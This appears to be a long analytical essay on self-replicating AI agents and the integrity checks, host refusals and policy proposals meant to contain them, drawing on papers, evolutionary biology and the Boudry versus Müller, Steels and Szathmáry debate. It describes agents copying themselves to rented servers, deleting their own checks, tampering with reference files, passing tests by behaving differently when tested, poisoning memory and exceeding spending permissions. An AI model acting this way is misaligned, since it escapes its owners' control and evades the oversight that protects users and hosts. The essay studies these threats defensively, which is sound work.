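A personality self-replicator is an agent that copies its text files to another server and starts itself there, while relying on an outside model for its reasoning. The argument for expecting such agents before models that steal their own weights is that they need much less. A model would have to copy a leading company's enormous, well-guarded weights, whereas a personality self-replicator has to copy a lightly guarded 50-kilobyte folder, rent a server and run a public installation program. Some hosts offer free servers, and an agent may be able to pay for one with its user's credit card or with money it earns online.

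If such agents began to spread without supervision, those better at finding servers and money, or more inclined to copy themselves, would leave more successors. Their files would keep changing as they spread. The personality in the files could spread whether or not it reflected anything real about the model, just as a chain letter can spread whether or not it is true.

The same argument comes with substantial reservations. The likely harms resemble those of computer viruses, such as scams, spam and stolen computing power, which can be costly and persistent. In 2021, police from eight countries took down the servers behind the malicious program Emotet, but it was spreading again within a year. Still, viruses do not threaten civilization, and an agent that depends on someone else's model is much less dangerous than a highly capable model that has escaped with its own weights.

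Dependence on others also makes these agents easier to stop. A hosting company can shut down the server, a model provider can refuse the agent's requests, and a payment company can block its payments. Each measure can fail, because the agent looks much like any other online program that uses a language model, and because it can switch providers. Nobody has good measurements of how reliably today's agents could keep themselves running this way, or how often they would try.

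An agent using an open model would not need a model provider, but it would need a machine powerful enough to run the model. The cheap household devices in Zhou and Freeman's experiment could run such a model only very slowly. For now, the agents that are easiest to copy also depend most on companies that could cut them off.

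## Integrity checks for prompts, memory and tools

A launcher that checks version 7's weights could also check the rest of the agent, since hashing a 50-kilobyte folder takes a fraction of a millisecond. But weights stay the same between releases, while an agent that keeps notes changes its folder every day. If the launcher rejected every change, it would reject everything the agent had learned. So the owner has to decide which text must match exactly and control the rest another way.

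### A manifest for the whole agent

Software companies keep bills of materials, which list every component of a program, so they can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an Agent Bill of Materials that would also cover weights, fine-tuning data, system prompts, starting memory and the servers that provide an agent's tools. The proposal has no agreed standard or working software yet.

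For the shop's agent, a manifest along these lines could contain:

| Part | What the manifest records | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | A hash of each file | The model itself, if an outside company runs it |
| System prompt and identity files | A hash of each file | The first message a successor receives |
| Scaffolding code | Hashes of the program and its libraries | Bugs that appear only in some situations |
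| Skills and tools | Hashes, permissions and dependencies | Whatever a remote tool sends back |
| Starting memory | A hash of one approved snapshot | Notes the agent adds later |
| Settings | The model's name and the threshold for starting copies | Settings on outside services |

The owner signs the whole list, and the launcher applies the same four tests to it as to the weights. An agent that changed the 100 to 50 in its configuration file could no longer pass that change on by copying the file.

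As with a model's files, separate signatures would let agents mix approved parts. Five prompts, three models and ten optional skills can be combined into 5 × 3 × 2^10 = 15,360 different agents, far too many to test. The prompt line "Never keep a customer waiting if more help is available" may be harmless in most of these agents but cause runaway copying in those that have a script for renting servers.

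Some differences between copies are unavoidable, because each copy needs its own name and passwords. *Code Is the Body* (2026) describes OurArk, a system whose agents create descendants by copying their own code. OurArk rewrites names and file paths in the copied files, so a descendant's hashes differ from its parent's even if nothing else has changed. An owner can avoid this mismatch by keeping such details in one small file with fixed fields and hashing everything else.

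Integrity checks are harder to apply to parts of an agent that run elsewhere. A remote tool server can send new instructions into the model's context at any time, and a hash of the server's program does not cover them. If another company runs the model, the agent's owner cannot hash the weights and has to rely on that company's attestation.

### Signed skills

Signing is more developed for skills than for any other part of the agent. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) presents Skillware, which packages a skill's code, instructions and tests with a manifest that identifies the publisher, and validates the manifest before loading the skill. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a bill of materials that lists an agent's skills and every skill they depend on, with a hash and permissions for each. The bill of materials uses an existing industry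 format, so companies can load it into the software they already use to track vulnerabilities.

*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that work together, ties each skill or tool to one agent's identity. A signed credential names the skill's holder, and other parties reject the credential if the skill needs more permissions than that agent has. A successor with its own identity therefore cannot present its parent's credentials, and somebody has to decide whether to issue it new ones. This control fails if the parent passes on its secret key, and it does not stop the successor from running a copied skill where nobody asks for a credential.

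A correctly signed manifest can still describe a skill wrongly. In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) compared the declared abilities of 49,943 skills in OpenClaw's registry with what the skills' code and instructions could do. They found at least one mismatch in 80% of the skills, and attributed 81.1% of the mismatches to developers' oversight and 18.9% to malicious intent. A successor inherits an undeclared ability in either case.

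*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) therefore treats signing and verification as separate steps. Until someone verifies that a skill behaves as described in its manifest, a person must approve every irreversible action the skill takes. After verification, only actions outside the manifest need approval. Under this rule, the script that the shop's agent installed for renting servers would need the owner's consent each time it spent money on a new copy.

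### Three policies for what a successor receives

An owner could give each successor only the approved starting state, the approved state plus reviewed changes, or everything its parent has.

Suppose the shop runs 20 agents. Every night it shuts them down and starts 20 successors, and some agents leave several successors while others leave none. Each agent makes 30 edits a day to its notes, rules and skills, for a total of 600. One edit in 1,000 makes an agent copy itself more often. Under the middle policy, the agents submit 5% of their edits for approval, and the owner spends two minutes reviewing each one and catches 90% of the harmful ones.

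| | Approved state only | Plus reviewed changes | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits passed on per day | 0 | Up to 30 | Up to 600 |
| Edits lost per day | 600 | At least 570 | Those of agents without successors |
| Reviewing time per day | None between releases | 1 hour | None |
| New variants that copy themselves more | None | About 1 a year | Up to about 220 a year |

An agent can still change during its working day, but a successor that starts with only the approved state does not inherit the change. The shop would lose useful lessons along with harmful ones, though it could still keep refund records in its order database, where every agent can look them up. The policy also has to cover the successor's first message, because a parent that may write a free-text briefing can use it to pass on what the launcher removed from the folder.

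The middle policy's results depend on which edits the agents propose. The table assumes that they pick edits at random, but an agent might favor an edit like "start a second copy before the Monday rush" because it seems useful. If the agents proposed every edit that increases copying, the owner would miss about 22 a year. Reviewing all 600 edits would take 20 hours a day.

Under this policy, approved changes go into the next release, so all 20 successors receive them. The agents remain identical, so selection has no differences to act on, but one bad approval reaches the whole population overnight. The owner can reverse it by withdrawing the release. If successors instead inherit everything, a bad edit starts in a single lineage and spreads only if it helps that lineage multiply, but removing it later means finding every agent that carries it.

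Inheriting everything means 30 changes per copy, about 6,000 times the mutation rate of bacteria. Some of these changes are not worth keeping. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* cites evidence that carefully chosen skill libraries improve agents' performance, but that accepting every skill an agent writes can worsen it.

OurArk lets descendants inherit nearly everything but keeps good records. Before an agent creates a descendant, the system confirms that the parent has no unrecorded changes and stores the identifier of its exact version. The descendant then receives the abilities and tests that its parent's code has accumulated, and can become a parent itself. An owner could trace an unwanted behavior in that code to the generation where it first appeared, but the record would not have stopped it from spreading.

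### Automaton: fixed laws and free prompts

Conway Research's *Automaton* is an open-source program for agents that pay for their own computing. Each agent, called an automaton, has a cryptocurrency wallet and stops when its balance reaches zero. A successful automaton can rent a new virtual machine, put money in a child agent's wallet, write the child's first prompt and leave it to run.

All automatons have the same constitution of three laws, ranked by priority. The first forbids harm and overrides even survival. The second requires an automaton to earn its living through honest work, without spamming or scamming anyone. The third forbids deception but requires the automaton to guard its strategy and prompt against strangers. Conway Research calls these laws immutable and says every child receives them.

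If this works as described, no lineage can delete or rewrite a law. Nearly everything else can still vary. The parent chooses the words of its child's first prompt. Each automaton writes and revises its own identity file, and can also edit its source code, install tools, create skills and change how often it wakes up. The program logs every modification and keeps the earlier versions, which lets the creator see what changed but doesn't prevent the change.

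Automatons meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. They vary, parents influence their children through the first prompt, and automatons that earn more can afford more children. Conway Research presents this as a feature: "Selection pressure decides which lineages survive."

The free text can also change what the fixed text means in practice. For example, a parent might tell its child that former customers would appreciate daily offers. The wording of the law against spam would not change, but the child might apply it more loosely than its parent did. If the offers brought in money, that reading of the law would spread.

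The project's README does not specify a hash or signature check on the child's copy of the laws. Correct copying does not replace such a check, because automatons can edit their own code. A launcher that no automaton can modify could compare the child's laws with a published hash before starting the child. It could also close the larger gap, in the child's first prompt, by building that prompt from an approved template.

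### Memory that has to change

Agents that run for weeks need to add memories between approvals. An append-only log like Sigstore's would expose later tampering with an entry, but it would not show whether the agent should have believed the entry.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) combines such a log with a record of which memories influenced which. Whoever writes an entry signs it, and the system estimates how strongly each earlier memory influenced it. If an untrusted memory's estimated influence is above a set threshold, the new entry counts as untrusted too. Suppose a customer's email leads to a note, the note to a summary and the summary to a rule. The rule is untrusted, however sensible it sounds, as long as the estimated influence is above the threshold at every step. If the estimate at any step is too low, the rule doesn't inherit the email's untrusted status.

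In a test that isolated the defense from the model's own behavior, MemLineage was the only one of three configurations that reduced successful attacks to zero in all three sets of tasks. It added less than a millisecond per operation. Ouyang and Hou also tried it in six banking scenarios with a deliberately vulnerable setup. MemLineage stopped every attack, while agents without a defense failed all six scenarios, and so did agents whose memories had signatures but no family tree. MemLineage's success here is weak evidence that it is reliable, because a defense that failed 30% of the time would still have a 12% chance of passing all six. The failure of signatures alone is more informative because it is consistent with how they work. Signatures identify who wrote a memory but not where its content came from.

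#### Keeping the origin through a summary

An agent's own summaries can hide where a memory came from. If the agent writes a note about a web page, the note appears to come from the agent. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, cites research showing that an unsafe influence can survive rewording and reuse, so searching new memories for copied phrases is not enough. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes that a trusted monitor record each memory's true origin and limit the actions the agent may base on that memory, however often the agent rewrites it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly uses the platform's records instead of the memory's wording to decide what the agent may do, and applies this check when the agent is about to take a risky action.

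The objection in the first of these papers is that MemLineage never lets legitimate information from an untrusted source lead to a sensitive action. This would be a serious problem for the shop, which usually pays refunds because of a stranger's email.

Favoring memories from trusted sources may achieve nothing if the preference is too weak. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a memory system that first screened the content of every new memory. The screen caught 83% of hidden instructions in a standard test but refused none of 360 planted memories. The system also favored trusted sources when it chose which memories to show the model. It ranked memories by similarity to the current question, and a trusted origin could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The planted memories had gained 0.32 in similarity, so the results were statistically indistinguishable from having no defense.

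With a heavier penalty for untrusted sources, none of the memories needed to answer the 120 test questions survived the ranking, and accuracy fell to about 4%. *Utility Under Attack* suggests reserving some places in the model's context for trusted memories, an idea nobody had yet implemented.

#### Checking text when it returns to the model

Text in a file has no effect on an agent until the model reads it. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, therefore place a check at that point. Files from a signed baseline start out clean. Files from outside are tainted, and so is anything the model writes after reading untrusted text. The basic rule is

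tainted file + reading it into the model's context + high-risk powers → refuse

High-risk powers include sending messages, running network tools and writing to files that load automatically. Ordinary programs can still process a tainted file, for example to check its format, as long as they do not pass its text to the model.

Zha and Wang add separate rules for different kinds of content:

- The agent cannot edit its identity files or core rules while it runs. Only a trusted update from outside, such as a signed one, can change them.
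- Notes for a particular task expire when the task's time is up, and cannot contain permissions or future tool calls.
- The agent can propose long-term memories, but a separate program accepts only those with an approved format, source, scope, level of authority and lifetime.
- After reading outside text such as an email, the agent loses its high-risk powers or needs approval to use them. It gets them back after a reset or an outside check.

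The first rule is similar to a signed system prompt. Zha and Wang proved that the rules together prevent planted text from spreading through files, as long as the software intercepts every relevant read and every high-risk action and never loses a file's label. They tried the defense on one agent platform, where it blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated and ordinary work continued. They have not published figures on how much it slows an agent.

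The shop would find the last rule hard to follow, because its agent reads strangers' emails and has to answer them, and each answer is a message to the outside. Someone would have to approve the replies, or a separate program would have to check them. Starting copies is easier to protect, because the agent doesn't need to be able to do it. A simple program can count the waiting emails and start approved copies when there are more than 100.

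The rule on long-term memory is probably the most useful for preventing heritable variation, because it also covers what the agent concludes from trusted sources. The owner did praise the extra copy on Monday, so a check of origins would accept that memory. But if the approved format contains only a customer number, a refund status and an expiry date, it has no place for "the owner likes extra copies". A successor could inherit different refund records but not a different attitude to copying. Adding a free-text comment field would make it possible to inherit such attitudes again.

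### When the text and its meaning come apart

A hash check rejects a corrected typo just as it rejects a deleted "not". In the simulated market where Claude reworded every prompt it passed on, hashes would have marked every prompt as new, whether or not the rewording changed behavior. An owner who wants to allow harmless changes has to read each change and run the old and new versions through the same tests.

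An unchanged file can also produce different behavior under a different model, as happened when Wilson and colleagues changed only the model behind their OpenClaw agents. The program routinely moves automatons to a cheaper model when their money runs low. A poorer automaton may therefore interpret the same three laws differently from a richer one, at a time when it is under the most pressure to earn.

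A manifest can tie a prompt to the exact weights its owner tested it with, and the launcher can refuse any other pairing. This does not work if an outside company runs the model and can replace it without changing its name. In that case, it helps to leave less to the model's judgment. Given the instruction "start a copy when the backlog is serious", one model might start a copy at 50 emails and its replacement at 200, whereas a program can start one at 100 emails whichever model is running.

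## Who enforces the checks, and selection for copies that escape them

A program that starts only approved copies stops being useful once the agent can edit it. If the program is stored in the agent's own folder, an agent that deletes the line that performs the check passes the deletion on to every successor. The deletion is itself a mutation, and it lets further mutations through.

Biologists know this problem from kill switches, genes that engineers add to bacteria so that the bacteria die if they spread too far. Each bacterium carries the switch in its DNA, so a mutation that breaks the switch lets that bacterium survive. According to *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria*, the risk of escape depends on how often mutations disable the switch and how large the population is. If a single gene controls the switch, a population large enough to use in a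 field will almost certainly produce bacteria that escape.

If one in every 10,000 copies of an agent loses its check, the chance that at least one of 100 copies loses it is about 1%. Among 100,000 copies, about ten would lose it, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 22,000. If a second check failed independently at the same rate, about one copy in 100 million would lose both. But an agent that edits its folder on purpose can remove both checks at once.

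### Four places to put a check

| Where the check runs | Who could remove it | What a lineage would gain |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent | The agent, or anyone who can edit its files | Freedom to vary in every later generation |
| In the parent, before it starts a successor | The parent | The same, because each successor becomes a parent without the check |
| At the host or model provider | The company's staff, or an intruder | Use of that company's machines or models until the company restores the check |
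| In the hardware | The chip's maker, someone with physical access, or whoever runs the key service | Decrypted weights, which it could then copy anywhere |

An agent can hash its own files when it starts and shut down if the result doesn't match a reference hash. This takes little compute and guards against accidental damage, but it protects only weakly against deliberate edits because the agent controls the files, the reference hash and the program that compares them. The software behind Conway Research's automatons has agent-level safeguards that block changes to the three laws and limit how often an automaton can modify itself. But an automaton can also run commands on its own machine and edit its own source code, and the README does not specify whether the safeguards cover the code that enforces them.

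Even evolution without foresight can produce programs that tamper with the reference copy. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes an experiment that bred computer programs and scored each one by comparing its output with target files. One program deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring program then gave perfect scores to it and all its peers. A launcher therefore has to keep its reference hashes where no agent can write, and treat a missing reference as a failed check.

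A parent agent that checks its successors resembles a cell that proofreads its DNA. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, cite an error rate of about one in 100,000 letters when a cell first copies its DNA, which proofreading and repair reduce by a factor of at least 100. A parent agent could reduce accidental errors by a similar factor. But a parent that wants to change its successor can skip the check, and the successor will then have no check for its own offspring.

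Hosts and model providers can enforce checks from outside the lineage. A cloud company can refuse to start an agent without an approved manifest, and a model provider can refuse its requests. Each new copy has to pass these checks again, because they aren't part of the agent's files and so no ancestor could have deleted them. However, a copy can inherit ways around them, such as the address of a careless host or a stolen password in its notes. Companies also lose a paying customer each time they refuse an agent, and a model provider sees only the text an agent sends, not the folder it runs from.

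Hardware-based key release is the hardest of the four checks to remove, because a machine receives the weights only after attestation and no edit to the agent's files can change the chip. But a lineage that got past it once could escape it permanently, by copying the decrypted weights to ordinary machines and passing them on to every descendant. A lineage built on a freely downloadable model doesn't need a key, so it would gain nothing by attacking this check.

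### How fast unchecked copies could take over

Suppose one agent in a million has lost its check, and unchecked agents leave 10% more successors than checked ones. Skipping the verification would save only seconds or minutes per copy. Most of the advantage would have to come from using machines that require a check, or from edits that make an agent copy itself more. After t generations, the ratio of unchecked to checked agents is

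10^-6 × 1.1^t

The two groups are equal in size when this ratio reaches 1, after ln 10^6 / ln 1.1, or about 145 generations. That takes about six days at one generation an hour, or nearly five months at one a day.

Unchecked agents make up 1% of the population only after 97 generations, about two thirds of the time they take to equal the checked agents in number. Until about then, an owner who inspected a random sample of 100 agents would probably find no unchecked ones. By generation 193, they make up 99% of the population.

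The size of the advantage matters much more than the starting share. If only one agent in a billion were unchecked at the start, the two groups would be equal in size after 217 generations. If one in a million were unchecked at the start, it would take almost 1,400 generations with a 1% advantage and 34 with a 50% advantage.

### When refusals are enough

Now suppose hosts refuse a share h of unchecked copies and accept all checked ones. If a checked agent leaves R successors on average, an unchecked one leaves

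m = 1.1 × R × (1 − h)

Unchecked agents decline relative to checked ones once h exceeds 1 − 1/1.1, or 9.1%. They die out only if m is below 1, which can require far more refusals. The table assumes that each checked agent leaves two successors.

| Unchecked copies refused | Successors per unchecked agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 | Equal to the checked agents after 145 generations |
| 5% | 2.09 | Equal after 314 generations |
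| 30% | 1.54 | A shrinking share, but growing numbers |
| 60% | 0.88 | 1,000 agents dwindle to one in about 54 generations |
| 90% | 0.22 | 1,000 agents dwindle to less than one in five generations |

If each checked agent left 20 successors, refusing 90% of unchecked copies would not stop unchecked agents from multiplying, because each would still leave 2.2 successors. If all the machines were full and checked agents only replaced themselves, refusing 10% would be enough. Limiting how fast agents can multiply therefore makes refusals more effective.

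The formula uses the share of copies refused, which can be much lower than the share of hosts that refuse, because an agent that one host refuses can try another. Suppose 90% of hosts refuse unchecked copies and an agent tries ten hosts at random for each copy. All ten refuse with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, so 65% of the copies find a host. With R at 2, the formula then gives 1.43 successors per unchecked agent, so the number of unchecked agents grows. If successors inherit a list of the hosts that accepted their parents, they will need fewer attempts. Hosts could counter this by sharing information about the agents they refuse, or by requiring every customer to prove who they are.

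A lineage that is dying out can still adapt before it disappears. When m is 0.22, each newly unchecked agent starts a lineage that averages 1/(1 − 0.22), or 1.28, members, including itself. When m is 0.88, the average is 8.3. Each member has a chance to find a way past the hosts, so a high refusal rate also reduces the number of chances.

### Why unchecked copying can be a disadvantage

An unchecked copy may inherit harmful changes as well as useful ones. If bad edits break one in eight unchecked copies, a 10% advantage becomes a disadvantage of about 4%, because 1.1 × 7/8 is 0.96. Selection then favors agents that kept their check, much as it favored populations that switched off their own mutation in Hintze's experiment.

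Selection for some other trait can have the same effect. *Early usage and meaning of evolvability* describes a thought experiment from a 1986 essay by Braterman, in which the members of a population differ in a trait P and in Q, the accuracy with which they copy themselves. A breeder who selects only for P also selects for accurate copying, because selected members with a Q of zero produce offspring with the whole original range of P. If the breeder keeps the top tenth each time, about 10% of these offspring pass the next selection, compared with all the offspring of a perfect copier.

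An owner can put copies that escape the checks at a greater disadvantage. *Coevolutionary dynamics of viruses and their defective interfering particles* discusses a proposed HIV treatment that uses stripped-down virus particles to interfere with the real virus. Rast and colleagues suggested in 2016 that any mutation that let HIV evade the particles would also make it much less fit, which would prevent resistance from evolving. Releasing the shop's passwords only to attested machines would have a similar effect, because an unchecked copy could not do its work without them. This disadvantage should far outweigh a 10% advantage from escaping, unless the copy can earn money elsewhere.

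The pressure towards exact copying is also weaker for agents than for organisms that mutate blindly, because an agent can test an edit and discard it if it does harm. One very useful edit can also make up for many bad ones. For example, bacteria that have lost a DNA repair gene sometimes take over a laboratory population because they are the first to acquire a helpful mutation, and the broken gene spreads along with it.

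### Digital organisms that played dead

A host could run each new copy in a test environment, instead of comparing files, and reject any that multiplied too fast. Lehman and colleagues report that Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in populations of small self-copying programs, tried something similar.

Ofria's digital organisms could run faster, and therefore replicate faster, by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how they coped with high mutation rates when they couldn't evolve to replicate faster. The system paused at every mutation, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

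Replication rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognize them and stop replicating. After the test, they resumed replicating at their improved speed.

Ofria then changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose because organisms evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. The system tested each mutant only when it arose, so if one passed by chance, its exact copies were not tested. Requiring ten independent tests would have reduced such an organism's chance of passing to about one in 1,000, but repetition would not have helped against organisms that recognized the test.

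Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the normal environment and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. The equivalent for AI agents is a launcher that counts how many copies each lineage starts and stops any lineage that exceeds its ancestor's rate. This works only if the launcher can detect every copy. Ofria could observe and delete every organism in the population, but nobody can do that with agents spread over many companies' servers.

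These organisms had no intelligence and no intention to deceive. The test removed every fast replicator that replicated fast during the test and left those that didn't. A hash check avoids this problem because it doesn't run the copy. An agent that suspects a test can change its behavior, but it can't change the hash of its files without changing the files, provided that an outside program reads the files that will actually run. Behavioral tests are unavoidable for successors that have to differ from their parents, and Ofria's experience is a good reason to keep measuring those successors after the test.

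### Breeders and ecosystems

Biologists and philosophers disagree about how likely AI agents are to evolve in this uncontrolled way. In 2023, Hendrycks argued that competition would favor selfish AI systems, which spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose a company uses two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and one that its daily operations depend on. The company is more likely to switch off the first, so the second survives even though nobody designed it to. Hendrycks also expects an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one with the rule "never break the law", because it has more options. Even if some developers build safe systems, less scrupulous systems from other developers could then displace them.

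In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a related warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. In ecosystems, cheating, parasitism and deception evolve even among very simple replicators, without the need for high intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the animals it infects.

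The three also think breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals, because farmers selected animals for traits such as milk or wool that did not help them escape, while developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help the systems escape. Any imperfect control over reproduction would also select for systems that can evade it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They conclude that humans must keep central, "absolute and complete" control over AI reproduction.

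Boudry replied in the same journal in July, drawing on the earlier work with Friederich. Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less like natural selection the more people direct it with foresight. Breeders selected dogs for obedience, and AI companies, regulators and customers mostly want helpful and obedient systems. In a longer version of the argument, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, people chose the tests that decided which agents could reproduce.

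Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had anticipated part of this reply. They argued that when anyone can download and modify a model, many users and competitors shape which versions spread, and some will select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different aims bred many kinds of dog, so a variety of users might make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish in the same way. People who breed AI for attacks may do great harm, but Boudry attributes this to their intentions, not to blind evolution.

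In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers, as the breeders of AI systems, have to judge complex systems by their behavior, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so, or exploited weaknesses in a host to make unauthorized copies. They accept that these abilities did not come from evolution, but say the abilities could make a shift to an ecosystem possible. They want regulation before there is proof because so much is at stake.

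In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged by appearance and behavior for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Precaution can also cause harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Boudry also doubts that language models really deceive anyone, because a model's future spread doesn't depend on whether its deception succeeds.

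That last point holds for a chatbot whose developer decides what to release, but not for an agent that can have successors only if it passes a test. Such a test can reward misleading behavior that has no intention behind it, as happened with Ofria's organisms. The comparison with dogs is also incomplete, because breeders could physically separate dogs, while an agent with a cloud account and permission to spend money can copy itself within minutes. However, experiments showing that agents can copy themselves are not evidence that unsupervised lineages already exist, and the reply to Boudry offers no such evidence.

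The two sides disagree less about policy than about how likely the danger is. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but expects some to get loose eventually, through accident or malice. Attempts to remove them would then select for those hardest to remove. Even so, Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt down disobedient ones.

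Müller and colleagues' position implies that integrity checks must run outside the agents and cover every host, since copies could evade them on any host left uncovered. The growth model supports a somewhat weaker requirement. Imperfect refusals can still eliminate unchecked copies if each copy leaves fewer than one successor on average, provided the copies die out before one finds a way past the checks. In Boudry's view, checks let breeders remain breeders, and several owners could each sign their own versions without a central authority. The shop's owner is clearly a breeder if the launcher accepts only signed copies, and much less so if the agent can edit its folder and start successors on its own.

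Hendrycks's argument implies that checks on individual agents would not affect selection in the market. A company can imitate a rival's successful agent without copying any files, so a hash check would not detect what the imitation had inherited. If checks slow companies down, those that skip them gain an advantage unless every company has to follow the same rules.

### Open models and uncooperative hosts

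Automatons can rent machines and use models through a service run by Conway Research, which lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each cut off an automaton that used their model. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without permission. Signatures on open weights help an honest operator confirm that a download is genuine, but an operator who wants an edited version can ignore them.

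Control then depends on the host, which could check each automaton before starting it because it provides the machines. But its business is selling computing power to self-copying agents, so it may have little incentive to check them. The service also lacks the identity checks that stopped many models in RepliBench, and it advertises that agents can rent machines and pay in cryptocurrency without a human account.

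Selection on how often a successful automaton copies itself, and on what it writes in its children's prompts, would be largely unsupervised even if every customer were satisfied. Boudry could reasonably say that the automaton is the product of breeding rather than of an ecosystem, with customers as the breeders, because it survives only if people pay for its work. But those customers choose a service and probably never see how it copies itself or what it tells its copies.

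Other hosts may not know that they are running agents. The household devices in Anthropic's study needed no password, and the owner of such a device is unlikely to check what is running on it. Computer viruses have used other people's machines like this for decades. Boudry and Friederich note that most viruses reproduce without mutating, so they can spread and do damage without evolving. An uncooperative host makes evolution possible, but agents also have to vary in ways that affect how they copy.

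Suppose hosts that check nothing own 20,000 machines out of a million, and each machine can run one agent. If all other hosts refuse unchecked copies, those copies can occupy at most 2% of the machines. But they compete with one another for that 2%, and selection favors any that can also get into the rest. If 20,000 copies each make 30 edits a day, they make 600,000 edits a day in total. Even if only one edit in 100 million opened a way past the other hosts' checks, this would happen about every five and a half months. The edited copy could exploit a badly configured launcher or persuade an employee to approve it, so it would not have to forge a signature, which is practically impossible.

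### What laws and proposals cover

The preamble to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists models that copy themselves as one of several risks. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect the models against cyberattacks. A California law signed in 2025 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. Neither law requires a hash or signature check each time an agent starts a copy.

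In a PNAS letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that many current frameworks would not detect when a single AI system becomes a population. They say that rules such as the EU's AI law and the risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, concentrate on matters like a model's capability, intended use and human oversight. They would also assess five properties: whether agents can start new instances; whether prompts, memories or code persist from one instance to the next; how these can change; what rewards some variants over others; and what outside systems the agents can reach.

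For high-impact agents, Rana and Singh propose that developers keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters and settings. They also say each variant of an agent should have a signature that its developer can revoke, and agents should not be able to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. These rules would cover the shop's configuration file as well as its weights. A host or launcher would still need to enforce the rules, but Rana and Singh address them to developers.

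As of December 4, 2026, the United States had no federal requirement to evaluate an AI system's risks before its release, according to the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft bill by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The bill would require independent safety testing and ban the most dangerous systems.

A bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna more directly addresses agents that remove their own checks. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that it would ban models from recursively improving themselves or changing their own objectives, containment or shutdown controls until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves. The agency would license frontier models and set rules to stop them escaping onto the internet. It would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, so it might pay little attention to a small company's agent running on a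 downloaded model. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, so those who run a check at a host or developer would have a personal reason to leave it on.
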